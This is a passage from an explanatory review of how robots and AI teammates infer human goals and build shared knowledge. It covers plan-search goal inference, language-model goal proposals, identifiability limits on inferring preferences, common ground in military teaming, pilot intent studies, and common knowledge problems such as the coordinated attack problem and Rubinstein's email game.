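The noisily rational model handles such mistakes badly because it treats them as errors in individual steps. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that such a model assigns a fair probability to people undoing their last few actions, so turning back gives little evidence about their goal. Failure is a worse problem, because Ramírez and Geffner's method assumes that the person can always still reach the goal. It therefore cannot identify the man as the goal once she has wasted the only key.

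*Sequential inverse plan search* (SIPS) puts the errors in the planning instead. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and no plan yet. The main tests used ten per goal.
2. For each hypothesis, it simulates someone who thinks ahead for a limited time. The simulated person examines a random number of possible situations, then sets off towards a promising one.
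3. As the real person moves, the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones.
5. It plans further only for hypotheses whose plan has run out or whose simulated person has met something unexpected.

A goal's posterior is its share of the total weight. Within the simulated search, the chance of examining situation s next is

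P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. This is the noisily rational formula again, with 1/γ in place of β, but here it governs what the person considers before moving. A return for the second key now makes sense for someone who wanted whatever is behind both doors and had not looked that far ahead. It makes little sense for someone who needed only one key.

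In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths through a maze of doors, keys and gems, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Six of the paths contained detours or failures. SIPS's estimates correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumes noise in each action. On one path where the agent went back for a key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80, and the rival method still gave the wrong gem a high probability after the agent had turned round. The sample is very small, but the difference is large, even though the rival method had the advantage of being given the paths in advance.

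The accuracy results are more mixed. Halfway along the paths in the gem maze, SIPS ranked the right goal first 74% of the time and the rival 60%, but by the three-quarter point the rival had risen to 80% and SIPS was still at 74%. In a test with 20 possible computer break-ins, the rival was more accurate throughout. Without its advance look, the rival did no better than chance in either test. When five volunteers supplied the paths, SIPS named the correct goal by the three-quarter point 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a word-stacking task.

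SIPS took about 3 seconds to start in the gem maze and then under a second per step. With 20 possible break-ins, it took over six minutes to start and averaged 28 seconds per step. It also has more settings to get right, including how long people think before they act, and it can treat a wide range of detours as poor planning.

### When turning back means a new goal

Some people who turn back have changed their minds. Jain and Argall's filter allows for this, but it cannot determine which earlier actions are still relevant. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a mason who moves indoors to fit wall panels because of rain. He can still use the water a robot has already brought him to rinse tools, but more mortar would be wasted.

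One robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which might belong to the current goal. While at least one subset fits a known way of reaching some goal, the robot assumes nothing has changed. When none fits, it infers that the person has switched goals and looks for earlier actions that fit the new behaviour. It discards the most specialised actions first, because general ones, such as fetching a bowl, are more likely to serve the new goal too. The robot also does chores that serve many goals, leaving the person to do the steps that reveal their goal.

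Ghose and colleagues tested this with simulated cooks who each switched recipes once, covering all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. With their method, the robot identified the new recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps than with the filter, even when the cook made a mistake at one step in ten. In a single demonstration with a physical robot, a member of the research team switched from making a smoothie to making a parfait. Their method detected the change when that person put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the filter detected it only at the last step.

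The robot took two to five seconds to choose each action, and it needed strict turn-taking, a complete list of recipes and a large set of ways to make them. It would still fail if the cook switched to something not on the list.

### When the goal is not on the list

If the rescuer in the straight corridor is heading for a gas valve just beyond the man, the robot can't infer it, because the valve isn't on its list of goals. The valve's prior is therefore zero, and multiplying it by any likelihood still gives zero. After the rescuer takes three steps left, the robot gives the man a probability of 0.95. That confidence comes largely from the valve's omission. If the list had included the valve with the same prior as the other two goals, the man and the valve would each have a probability of 0.49.

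The person may want something unforeseen if no listed goal explains their behaviour well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) measures how well a goal explains it with *situational confidence*, a value of β that the robot estimates from the person's behaviour. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), if β falls below a threshold for every known goal, the robot concludes that the real one is missing, learns it and adds it to the list. Each added goal requires more planning next time, although a computer can plan for several goals at once.

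This rule would flag a rescuer who paced up and down looking for a dropped radio, but not the one going to the valve, because her steps fit "going to the man" perfectly. The method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how the person behaves. Longer and more flexible lists of goals make the check harder, because something on them will usually fit.

People infer goals without a written list of possible ones. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that they guess a goal from what a person has done so far, then check whether someone with that goal would have acted that way. In the paper's test, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell any English word the blocks allow. The stack "ink" brings "pink" to mind. If the agent then puts a T on the P block, "pink" is a poor guess, because the agent would have to take the T off to use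 the P.

Their program makes a few such guesses at every step. It weights each guess by how well the word explains the actions, divided by how likely the program was to propose that word. The division keeps a word from gaining weight just because the program proposes it often.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's guesses with those of 100 people, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. The best version, which kept only two guesses at a time, scored 0.35. A full calculation over every possible word (145 to 807, depending on the puzzle) scored 0.31, and guessing without the check scored at most 0.32. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. The differences between the models are small, but the program matched people slightly better than the full calculation did and used far less computation. The true word still received an average probability of only 0.15 to 0.18, since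 many words can begin the same way.

### Goals from words and actions

Completing a word from its letters is easy to program, but *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose goals in a kitchen. Its system, BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), starts with the cook's first action and a loose request, such as one for something sweet and healthy.

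After each action, a language model condenses the request and the history into one sentence, lists goals that would fit, and scores each one. Goals that the latest action no longer supports drop off the list, and new ones can appear. For instance, if a cook who wants a healthy breakfast fetches oats and fruit, the list might contain fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait.

The robot chooses its next action by looking a few turns ahead. It scores each possible action by how strongly it relates to the listed goals and the cook's requests, picks the sequence with the highest total, carries out the first action and then plans again. The robot can therefore choose an action that suits several goals before it has identified the right one.

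BALI may also ask a question. It measures uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), and asks when

H > c × log n

where n is the number of goals on the list and c is the cost of interrupting, which is high just after a question and falls with time. Because log n is the largest value H can take, the rule compares c with uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum. With four equally likely goals, that fraction is 1. If one goal has 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, it is 0.42, so the robot stays quiet unless c has fallen below that.

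The robot picks the question whose answer should reduce H the most. Asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled would separate oatmeal from parfait. But the robot decides whether to interrupt based on how uncertain it is, without checking that the best available question would help much.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated trials. Each paired two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", with one of 30 recipes that satisfied both. The recipes averaged about 23 steps. The simulated cook never made a mistake, so any extra steps were due to the robot. In the open case, the robot did not have the list of recipes.

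| Method, open case | Extra steps | Top guess right | Right goal in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Large language model alone | 11.4 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD (dialogue only) | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

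The language models alone picked each action without planning ahead. GOOD, an earlier system by Ma and colleagues, has a language model play the cook under each possible goal and updates each goal's probability based on what the real cook says. When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was hardly better than GOOD's, but it wasted only about a third as many steps. Most of that reduction probably came from planning ahead and choosing actions that suited several likely dishes. Asking about two questions per meal improved BALI's top guess.

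Ghose and colleagues report that when BALI could ask questions, its last wrong guess came within the first 7% of the interaction. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where its top guess is right less than 80% of the time and so must be wrong for more than 7% of the interaction. The counts of extra steps seem to be safer evidence.

In the closed case, where the robot had the list of 30 recipes, BALI wasted 1.9 steps without questions and 1.6 with them, compared with 6.2 for the small language model alone and 5.0 for GOOD. Adding known ways to make each recipe cut the waste to 0.12 steps, and to zero when the robot could ask questions. A method that ignored language but had the recipes and the ways to make them wasted 2.1 steps. That is fewer than BALI wasted in the open case with questions and the large model, so a good list helps a great deal where one exists.

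There is little evidence from real kitchens. Three members of the research group who had not worked on the project each cooked one mock meal with a robot arm. The robot started blending too early in one trial and poured unwanted oil in another. Each update took 12 to 14 seconds. The simulated cooks never changed goals, so BALI's handling of a change of mind is untested.

### Leaving room for "none of these"

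A generated list of possible goals can still omit the true one. Someone who boils water and fetches a jar may be sterilising the jar, and the robot will not find that goal in a list of dinners, however often it revises the list. The cooking trials hardly tested for such omissions, because the recipes were ordinary dishes and a language model had written the preferences using those recipes as examples.

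An obvious precaution is to add "none of these" to the list with a prior of, say, 0.10. But to update that probability, the robot needs an estimate of how likely each action is if the person wants something not on the list. One option is to treat such a person's moves as random. In the corridor, with the man and the fuse box at 0.45 each, "none of these" would rise to 0.19 if the rescuer went left and then right three times. If she took three steps straight towards the valve, it would fall to 0.06, even though "none of these" was the correct answer.

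A better assumption is that she is walking purposefully to some unknown place, equally likely to be on either side. The probability of "none of these" then stays at 0.10 as she walks left, instead of falling. To raise it, the robot would need to know more about where unlisted goals tend to be, or see something that the listed goals explain badly. It sees that when she walks past the man, but by then she has almost reached the valve.

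## What background knowledge must the person and the machine share?

Even a complete list of goals would not let the robot work out what the rescuer wants from her movements alone. It also has to assume something about how she turns what she wants into what she does. When she goes left towards the man, two explanations fit equally well:

- She wants to reach him, and she picks the actions that serve her wishes best.
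- She wants to avoid him, and she picks the actions that serve her wishes worst.

The second is absurd, but it predicts every step she takes just as well as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour always leaves room for such a twin. They describe a person in two parts. A *reward function*, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a *planner*, p, turns those scores into behaviour, π. Now define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Reversing both parts changes nothing that an observer can see:

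π = p(R) = (−p)(−R)

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner that turns rewards into actions is strange enough. For example, the rescuer might want nothing and turn left only because that is the next step in a script.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation. The corridor calculation illustrates this if we drop its assumption that β is positive. Suppose the robot considers β equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, where a negative value means that she favours the less efficient route. If the two goals start out equally likely, the probability that her goal is the man stays at 0.5 however far left she walks, because a rescuer with a negative β who wanted the fuse box would walk that way too. If the robot is 99% sure that β is positive, that probability can approach 0.99 but never exceed it.

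Occam's razor, which favours the simpler explanation, is the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce the explanation. By that measure the reversed rescuer is about as simple as the sensible one, since picking the worst action takes about as much code as picking the best. The script is also simple, because it needs little more than the behaviour itself. They argue that a realistic account would be longer, because it has to record which behaviours are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

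Critics dispute that last step. They argue that a realistic account may be long and still be the shortest way to reproduce what a person does. They add that the same reasoning would undermine physics, where a "law" that just lists everything that ever happens also fits all the observations. These are fair objections to the claim about scripts, but they do not resolve the case of the reversed rescuer.

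To rule out the possibility that a rescuer wants to fail and is choosing badly, the robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't get these from observation alone. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. In a rescue, the ordinary assumption that she is trying to succeed and usually takes the easier route helps a lot. The noisily rational model with a positive β includes this assumption.

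Even if an observer assumes that a person is acting sensibly, her actions may fit more than one goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win, since the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, since his confidence suggests that he has the winning pair. Matching the bet is sensible in either case, so to tell which goal she has, an observer must know how she judges Bob's hand or see her play when she knows his cards.

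### What goes wrong when a piece is missing

The robot is in a similar position at the smoky junction. Once it assumes that the rescuer is sensible, its conclusion depends on what it thinks she knows and what it thinks the job involves.

A *task model* is a machine-readable description of the tasks in a domain, their parts, their order and what each requires. Some cockpit software relies on one. Suppose crews secure the way out before they move a casualty, so after the rescuer finds the man, she walks back up the corridor to wedge a door open. If the robot's task model lacks that step, the robot infers that she has given up on him.

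The robot also needs to know what the building is like now, which is hard to track during a fire. If the ceiling has come down across the short route to the bedroom, she will go round the other way. On the robot's old map, that way is ten steps longer, so with β = 0.5 the robot calculates a less than 1% chance that someone heading for the man would take it, and wrongly infers that she is heading for the electrical cabinet.

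Sometimes the robot has information that she lacks. Its heat camera may show the man lying behind the bed when all she can see is smoke, so she looks in and walks on. If the robot assumes that she can see what its camera shows, it will infer that she is looking for something else, when it should tell her where he is.

The person and the robot can each misjudge what the other is able to do. She finds the man but can't lift him alone, so she waits for the robot. If the robot overestimates her strength, it may infer from her waiting that he doesn't need to be moved. If she wrongly believes the robot can climb stairs, she will go up ahead of it and expect the stretcher to follow.

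Knowing teammates' roles mainly affects the prior. If the robot had known at the junction that a second crew was dealing with the power, it might have started with a 95% probability that she was heading for the man, instead of 50%. Her left turn would then have raised that to nearly 99%, instead of 80%. Without that knowledge, the robot may cut the power first as a precaution while the man waits for a stretcher.

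Speech can also mislead the robot. Suppose this crew calls a room "clear" after searching it and finding nobody. If the robot takes the word to mean "free of obstacles", it will respond to "bedroom clear" by bringing the stretcher to an empty room.

A robot that doesn't know a firefighter's priorities may misread a detour. She might take a longer corridor to keep a fire door between her and the flames, because she puts a safe retreat ahead of speed. A robot that counts only steps will look for a goal that makes the route efficient, such as reaching a cabinet, and miss that she is going to the man she is trying to rescue. She also has to leave when her air alarm sounds, even if she is within sight of him. A robot that doesn't know this rule will infer that she no longer wants to save him, and may then take away the stretcher that the next rescuer needs.

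More observations wouldn't correct most of these errors, and could make some worse. For example, the machine treats every extra step she takes around the fallen ceiling as further evidence that the cabinet is her goal.

### One order and several possible gaps

Partners often don't discover that their background knowledge differs until they disagree about what to do. In *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022) trace one such disagreement to its possible causes. A human operator and a software agent are monitoring an airspace together. The agent would send a friendly aircraft, hawk1, to identify a possibly hostile one, track 313, but the operator sends hawk1 on patrol instead.

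Wray and colleagues build on the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of common ground, which divides it by time and by basis. The divisions by time are what the partners bring to the job, what has happened openly between them since, and what is going on now. The divisions by basis are *personal* common ground, which comes from what the partners have seen and done together, and *communal* common ground, which comes from what they can expect any person, or any member of their profession, to know. The first three rows of the table list personal common ground, and the rest list communal common ground.

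| Basis | Example of a gap | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | "The threats on the left" could mean left of the screen or left of hawk1 | The partners discuss different aircraft |
| Joint actions | They understand the situation or the procedures differently | They disagree about which actions are open to them |
| Shared history | The agent has no memory of yesterday's session | It can't follow a reference to how they solved a similar problem |
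| Common sense | The operator expects others to deal with track 313, which they have already targeted | The agent takes the patrol order to mean that track 313 is harmless |
| Facts | The agent lacks access to a relevant fact | It misjudges the situation (rare, given the training) |
| Procedures | The agent still has the old tactics | It wants to identify an aircraft that the new tactics say to ignore |
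| Norms | Nobody has written the custom down | The agent has no text to learn it from |
| Culture | Partners from different countries use different words | They misunderstand each other |

The patrol order fits several of these rows. The operator may know that someone else is handling track 313, may be following newer tactics, or may not have noticed the aircraft.

Wray and colleagues consider two gaps the most pressing. One is weak common ground at the start, especially in tactics and norms, which change often. The other is the difference between how people and machines perceive, remember and pay attention. This ranking is an informed judgement based on their experience building military systems, talks with other specialists and documents such as procurement requirements. It concerns military teams with a lot of shared training, and a team of strangers might well have more trouble with culture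 or vocabulary.

The proposed remedy is an agent that keeps three models, called Me, They and We. The Me model holds the agent's own view of the situation, with links to the knowledge behind it. The They model holds its estimate of what the operator knows, allowing for limited attention and fading memory. The We model records where the two agree and where they may not. In the example, the patrol order is evidence that the operator has missed track 313. Suppose the agent had put the chance of that at 10%. It thinks an operator who had missed the aircraft would order a patrol 90% of the time, and one who had seen it would do so 20% of the time. The order then raises the agent's estimate to 33%.

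Such a record would let the agent choose which discrepancies to mention, since raising all of them could overwhelm the operator. It could point out the aircraft immediately and wait to raise a difference in tactics until after the mission, when the operator has time to teach it the new ones. Wray and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and do not report testing it.

### When partners see different problems

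People can have the same facts and still form different intentions, because they disagree about what kind of problem they are facing. Interviews with seven Swedish experts give a good example. Four were experienced fighter pilots, one controlled uncrewed aircraft from the ground, and two were specialists in uncrewed aircraft operations. Each spent an hour playing the pilot in an imagined mission around 2040, in which a crewed fighter and an uncrewed "wingman" search for possibly hostile vessels. The researchers then modelled the pilot's intent at six levels:

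1. *Frame*: what kind of situation the pilot takes this to be.
2. *Effects*: the goals, which here are completing the mission, safety and security.
3. *Values*: the measures and limits that govern trade-offs, such as acceptable risk and the rules of engagement.
4. *Courses of action*: plans, standard procedures and contingency plans.
5. *Implementation*: what the pilot is doing at the moment, such as flying, navigating or communicating.
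6. *Physical means*: the aircraft, data links, weather and other objects involved.

In one part of the mission, a ground operator hands control of the wingman to the pilot. The experts all saw this handover as safety-critical and needing close coordination, and they described much the same intent. The pilot uses the flight plans to find the wingman near the meeting point and checks its identity and condition, probably by radio. During the transfer, the pilot monitors the data link and must be able to cancel or refuse it. Afterwards, the pilot confirms that the transfer worked. With this procedure as background knowledge, a wingman could predict most of the pilot's actions without inferring anything unusual.

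Later, the data link fails without warning. Everyone would first try to restore it, but if that didn't work, their intentions split three ways.

| Who | Saw the lost link as | Would then |
|---|---|---|
| Three pilots and the ground operator | An acceptable risk | Continue the mission and track the wingman in case it left its search plan |
| Two specialists in uncrewed aircraft | A danger to people and property | Abort, and expect the wingman to land or crash at a designated site |
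| One pilot | A threat to secret information | Abort, and possibly destroy the wingman |

All seven responded to the same event. The first group considered it normal in bad weather or at long range, so the mission kept its priority and the search plan still applied. The last pilot was mainly concerned about the information aboard, which made destroying the aircraft reasonable. A small difference at the top level changed the goals, the plan and the actions below it.

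An AI wingman can't ask about the pilot's intent over a broken link. If the pilot tracks it on radar, that could be a step in both checking that it is all right and preparing to shoot it down. To infer the pilot's intent, the wingman would need to know beforehand which risk this pilot would put first.

Seven people are too few to show how common each response is, and what pilots say in an interview may differ from what they do in the air. The split also partly follows their jobs, since both specialists in uncrewed aircraft gave the same answer. The researchers also reviewed eight documents on uncrewed aircraft and found no contingency plans in them, though the experts they interviewed described such plans as common and essential. An engineer who built a task model from those documents alone would have left out the plans the wingman needs most when the link fails.

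### Ranking what matters

A wingman could know the frame, goal and plan and still carry out the plan in a way the pilot dislikes. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, focuses on this part of intent. The person tells the machine what to do, and the machine infers *how* the person wants it done.

*Operationalized intent* represents the "how" in two parts. The first is a ranked list of *quality goals*, such as staying in the air as long as possible or keeping the target in view. These goals often conflict. For example, flying fast to arrive on time uses fuel that could keep the aircraft up longer. The second is a list of constraints, each marked as normal, enforced or overridden. A rule against going below a minimum safe altitude becomes "enforced" when it limits what the autopilot does, and the pilot has to override it to land.

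Schneider tested the rankings with four pilots and three sensor operators from a US drone squadron, who had about 1,500 flight hours each on average. Each of them flew three simulated missions, with interruptions such as a generator failure or a new airspace restriction. At set points, the experimenter paused the simulation and asked the operator to rank nine quality goals. Schneider compared any two rankings by adding up the differences in position:

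D = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / 40

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the positions of goal i in the two rankings, and dividing by 40 makes D range from 0 (identical) to 1. Swapping only the top and bottom goals gives D = 0.4, and the average D for two random rankings is about 0.67.

Operators' priorities shifted considerably during a mission. They often changed little from one pause to the next, but the two most different rankings an operator gave in a mission were generally more than 0.4 apart. A machine that learned an operator's priorities only at take-off would therefore soon be working from an outdated list.

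Agreement between operators was mixed. Schneider compared their rankings at 19 points in the missions. The typical difference was significantly above 0.4 at 12 points and significantly below it at only two. Even so, the operators nearly always agreed more than chance would predict. Schneider concludes that intent was reasonably cohesive, but only after excluding the operator who differed most in each mission and one whose simulator had failed. Those exclusions cut the number of points significantly above 0.4 to four. An aircraft's systems must work with its pilot even if that pilot has unusual priorities, so the full results seem the better guide. They suggest that shared training gives a machine a useful starting point but not a reliable ranking for a particular person.

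Schneider also trained a program to estimate the rankings from data such as the aircraft's position, the weather and the operator's use of the controls. It learned from 16 of the 21 recorded missions and was tested on the other five, where its median error was between 0.40 and 0.45, depending on the version. The best version matched an operator's rankings about as well as another operator would have, or slightly better. The task was made easier by data on who the operator was and which goal that person currently ranked first. No artificial teammate acted on the estimates, so the study doesn't show whether they would improve a team's work.

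One of the program's failures came from missing background knowledge. Its error jumped in the third mission when the operator briefly lost the link to the aircraft. Schneider found that the program's data had not included whether the link was working.

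## When does each need to know that the other knows?

When the communication link drops, neither partner can be sure what the other has heard. Often this does little harm. If the robot infers that the rescuer wants a stretcher and sets one down beside her, she can use it even if she wasn't expecting it. The uncertainty matters much more when the job needs both of them.

Suppose the rescuer finds the man pinned under a fallen beam. She can reach one end, and the robot can reach the other from the next room, though neither can see the other. Lifting together would free the man, but if only one lifts, the beam tips and drops back. The robot may have inferred her goal correctly and still have no good reason to lift, because lifting helps only if she lifts too. She will lift only if she expects the robot to, and that depends on what she thinks the robot knows.

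### Levels of knowing

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, build the definition of common knowledge in steps. For a fact F, let E(F) stand for "everyone in the group knows F". Then

E¹(F) = E(F)

Eᵏ⁺¹(F) = E(Eᵏ(F))

C(F) = E¹(F) and E²(F) and E³(F), and so on without end

If F is "the beam is free to move", E²(F) means that the rescuer and the robot each know that they both know F. Common knowledge, C(F), requires that they both know F, both know that they both know it, and so on without limit.

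The philosopher David Lewis first studied common knowledge to explain conventions. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a red light, which can serve as a signal to stop because its meaning is common knowledge among drivers. Robert Aumann later gave game theorists an equivalent definition. It starts with the actual situation, adds every situation that someone in the group can't tell apart from it, then every situation that someone can't tell apart from those, and so on. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in all of these situations.

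Some tasks need only the first few levels. Halpern and Moses describe children who have been playing in mud. In a version with two children, Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already knew what he announced, but Alice did not know that Bob knew, because she thought she might be clean, in which case he would have seen no mud. After the announcement, when Bob can't answer "yes" to the first question, she realises that he must see mud on her. He reasons the same way, and both answer "yes" to the second question.

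Solving this puzzle requires E², or E³ with three muddy children. If the father had told each child privately, they would never have worked it out.

### Two generals and a messenger

For a lift that must not fail, no finite level of knowing that the other knows is enough. The classic demonstration is the *coordinated attack problem*, which computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but whoever attacks alone will lose. Neither will attack unless sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

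General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. B sends a confirmation, which also arrives. Now A knows that B knows, but B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and B realises that A won't attack without it. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, and the generals still need another level however many messages arrive.

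No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a plan guarantees a joint attack once a certain number of messages have arrived, and no plan can do so with fewer. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general must attack even if it didn't. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no plan works with fewer. The minimum can't be zero either, because B would then have to attack on a plan that B had never heard of.

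Halpern and Moses show that the generals lack common knowledge. If their plan can't fail, A knows when attacking that B is attacking too, because the plan has B attacking in every situation that A can't tell apart from the actual one. The same is true of B. So whenever both attack, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on, which makes the attack common knowledge. But if any message may fail to arrive, and a sender who hears nothing can't rule out that it failed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been so without them. Generals with such a plan therefore never attack. No plan can guarantee even that if one of them attacks, the other eventually will.

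Partners can still rely on what they arranged beforehand. If both can read the same clock, the time is common knowledge between them, so generals who had agreed in advance to attack at five would need no messenger. Fighter crews' contingency plans for a lost data link work in the same way.

Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose the rescuer's message takes either no time or one second to reach the robot, and neither can tell which. She has to wait a second before she can be sure that the robot has received it. The message may have arrived instantly, so the robot has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that she is sure. But the message may also have arrived a second late, so she can't be sure that the robot knows this until two seconds after sending it. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes another second,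 so the message never becomes common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues point out that the same would be true if the delay were a nanosecond. If she instead includes the sending time from a clock they share, the message becomes common knowledge one second after that time.

Real clocks are never perfectly in step, and two listeners never take in a remark at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, even people can't gain common knowledge of anything new. Yet people do lift beams together, so the requirement must be too strict. Fagin and colleagues suggest either measuring time more coarsely, so that nearly simultaneous events count as simultaneous, or asking for looser coordination. Two people lifting a beam can start perhaps half a second apart. Halpern and Moses define a weaker state, *ε-common knowledge*, in which everyone comes to know the fact within ε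 seconds of each other. A broadcast can create it if it is certain to reach everyone within that time.

### How confirmations can stop joint action

A radio in a burning building offers no such certainty, so the rescuer has to settle for good odds. Say that lifting together is worth 1 to each partner, lifting alone costs 2, and holding back is worth 0. If she gives probability q to the robot lifting, then lifting is worth

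q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−2) = 3q − 2

to her. She should lift if q is at least 2/3, and so should the robot if it is at least that sure of her.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that partners can exchange a great many messages and still behave quite differently from partners with common knowledge. In a version for the beam, the beam may be stuck, in which case anyone who lifts loses 2. Only the rescuer can see whether it is stuck. If it is free, her radio automatically sends a message, the robot's radio automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 0.1 chance of failing.

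1. Suppose the robot has heard nothing. In the worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the unfavourable case has a prior of 0.51. On that figure, either the beam is stuck (0.51) or it is free and the message failed (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). The robot is therefore about 91% sure that the beam is stuck, and it holds back.
2. Suppose the rescuer sees that the beam is free but hears nothing back. Either her message failed (0.1) or it arrived and the confirmation failed (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that her own message failed is 0.1/0.19, which equals 1/(2 − 0.1), or about 0.53. In that case the robot has heard nothing and holds back. The chance that it lifts is at most 0.47, which is below 2/3, so she holds back too.
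3. Suppose the robot has received her message but no reply to its confirmation. By the same arithmetic, there is a 0.53 chance that she never got the confirmation. She would then be holding back, so the robot holds back.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so neither partner ever lifts. When the beam is free, at least ten messages in a row get through about 35% of the time. Both partners then know that the beam is free, know that the other knows, and so on for several more levels, but they still don't lift.

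A better radio doesn't help. With a loss rate of one in a thousand, a sender who hears nothing back still gives a probability of just over one half to their own message having failed. (*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, reports that the result also survives more realistic message timing and more than two players: *Faulty Communication* adds that it may survive when players choose whether to communicate.)

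The argument depends on the penalty for lifting alone. If that penalty were less than 0.9 instead of 2, a 47% chance that the partner also lifts would justify lifting, and the argument would fail at its second step. The argument also requires both partners to follow every step and to expect the same of each other. A rescuer who has seen ten confirmations will probably just lift. If the robot assumes that she reasons like a player in Rubinstein's game, it will hold back and leave her lifting alone, so it would do better to predict what she will actually do.

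### One message and an agreed rule

The partners can do much better by turning off the confirmations. They agree that if the beam is free, the rescuer will send one message and lift at the time stated in it, and that the robot will lift if it receives the message. She is then 90% sure the robot will lift, which is above the 2/3 she needs. On average, lifting is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to her. If the robot receives the message, it can be certain she will lift.

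The radio is only as reliable as before, but she no longer expects a reply. Silence therefore gives her no information, and her belief stays at 0.9 instead of falling to 0.47.

The table compares some possible rules, given that the beam is free.

| Rule | Both lift | Rescuer lifts alone | Robot lifts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless automatic confirmations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One message, no confirmation | 90% | 10% | 0% |
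| One message and one confirmation, which she must receive before lifting | 81% | 0% | 9% |
| Three copies of one message, any of which is enough | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

A single confirmation takes time and makes the joint lift less likely, but it shifts the risk of lifting alone from the rescuer to the robot, because whoever sends the last message bears that risk. If a failed lift could injure the rescuer but only dent the robot, the shift may justify a drop of nine percentage points in the chance of a joint lift. Sending the message three times looks better still, but the 99.9% figure assumes that the copies fail independently, and a thick wall might block all three.

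These odds also assume that messages fail by accident. If someone jammed the radio, the one-message rule would leave the rescuer lifting alone every time. Varghese and Lynch devised a method that limits this risk. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses it. Before the first message, one partner secretly rolls a fair die with R sides and attaches the result to its messages. Over R rounds, each partner counts the levels of "everyone knows" it has reached, and it acts only if its count is at least the number on the die. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the partners disagree only if the die landed on the higher count. The probability of this is at most 1/R.

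This holds whichever messages the jammer blocks, as long as the jammer can't see the die. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method with R rounds can guarantee a lower risk of disagreement. Reducing the risk to 1% therefore takes a hundred rounds, which two machines might manage but a person speaking into a radio could not.

### Belief that is common enough

One message supports a joint lift when ten confirmed ones don't, even though the partners with ten messages have reached more levels, so the number of levels can't explain the difference. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) offers a better measure by replacing knowledge with sufficiently strong belief. A fact is *common p-belief* if each partner gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p to all of them doing so, and so on without end.

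It isn't necessary to check every level. It is enough to find an event that has two properties whenever it happens:

- everyone gives at least probability p to its having happened
- everyone gives at least probability p to the fact in question

Under the one-message rule, the event can be "the robot has received the message". When the robot has received the message, it is certain that it has, and the rescuer assigns this a probability of 0.9. Both are certain that the beam is free. It is therefore common 0.9-belief that the beam is free, and 0.9 is more than the 2/3 that the lift requires.

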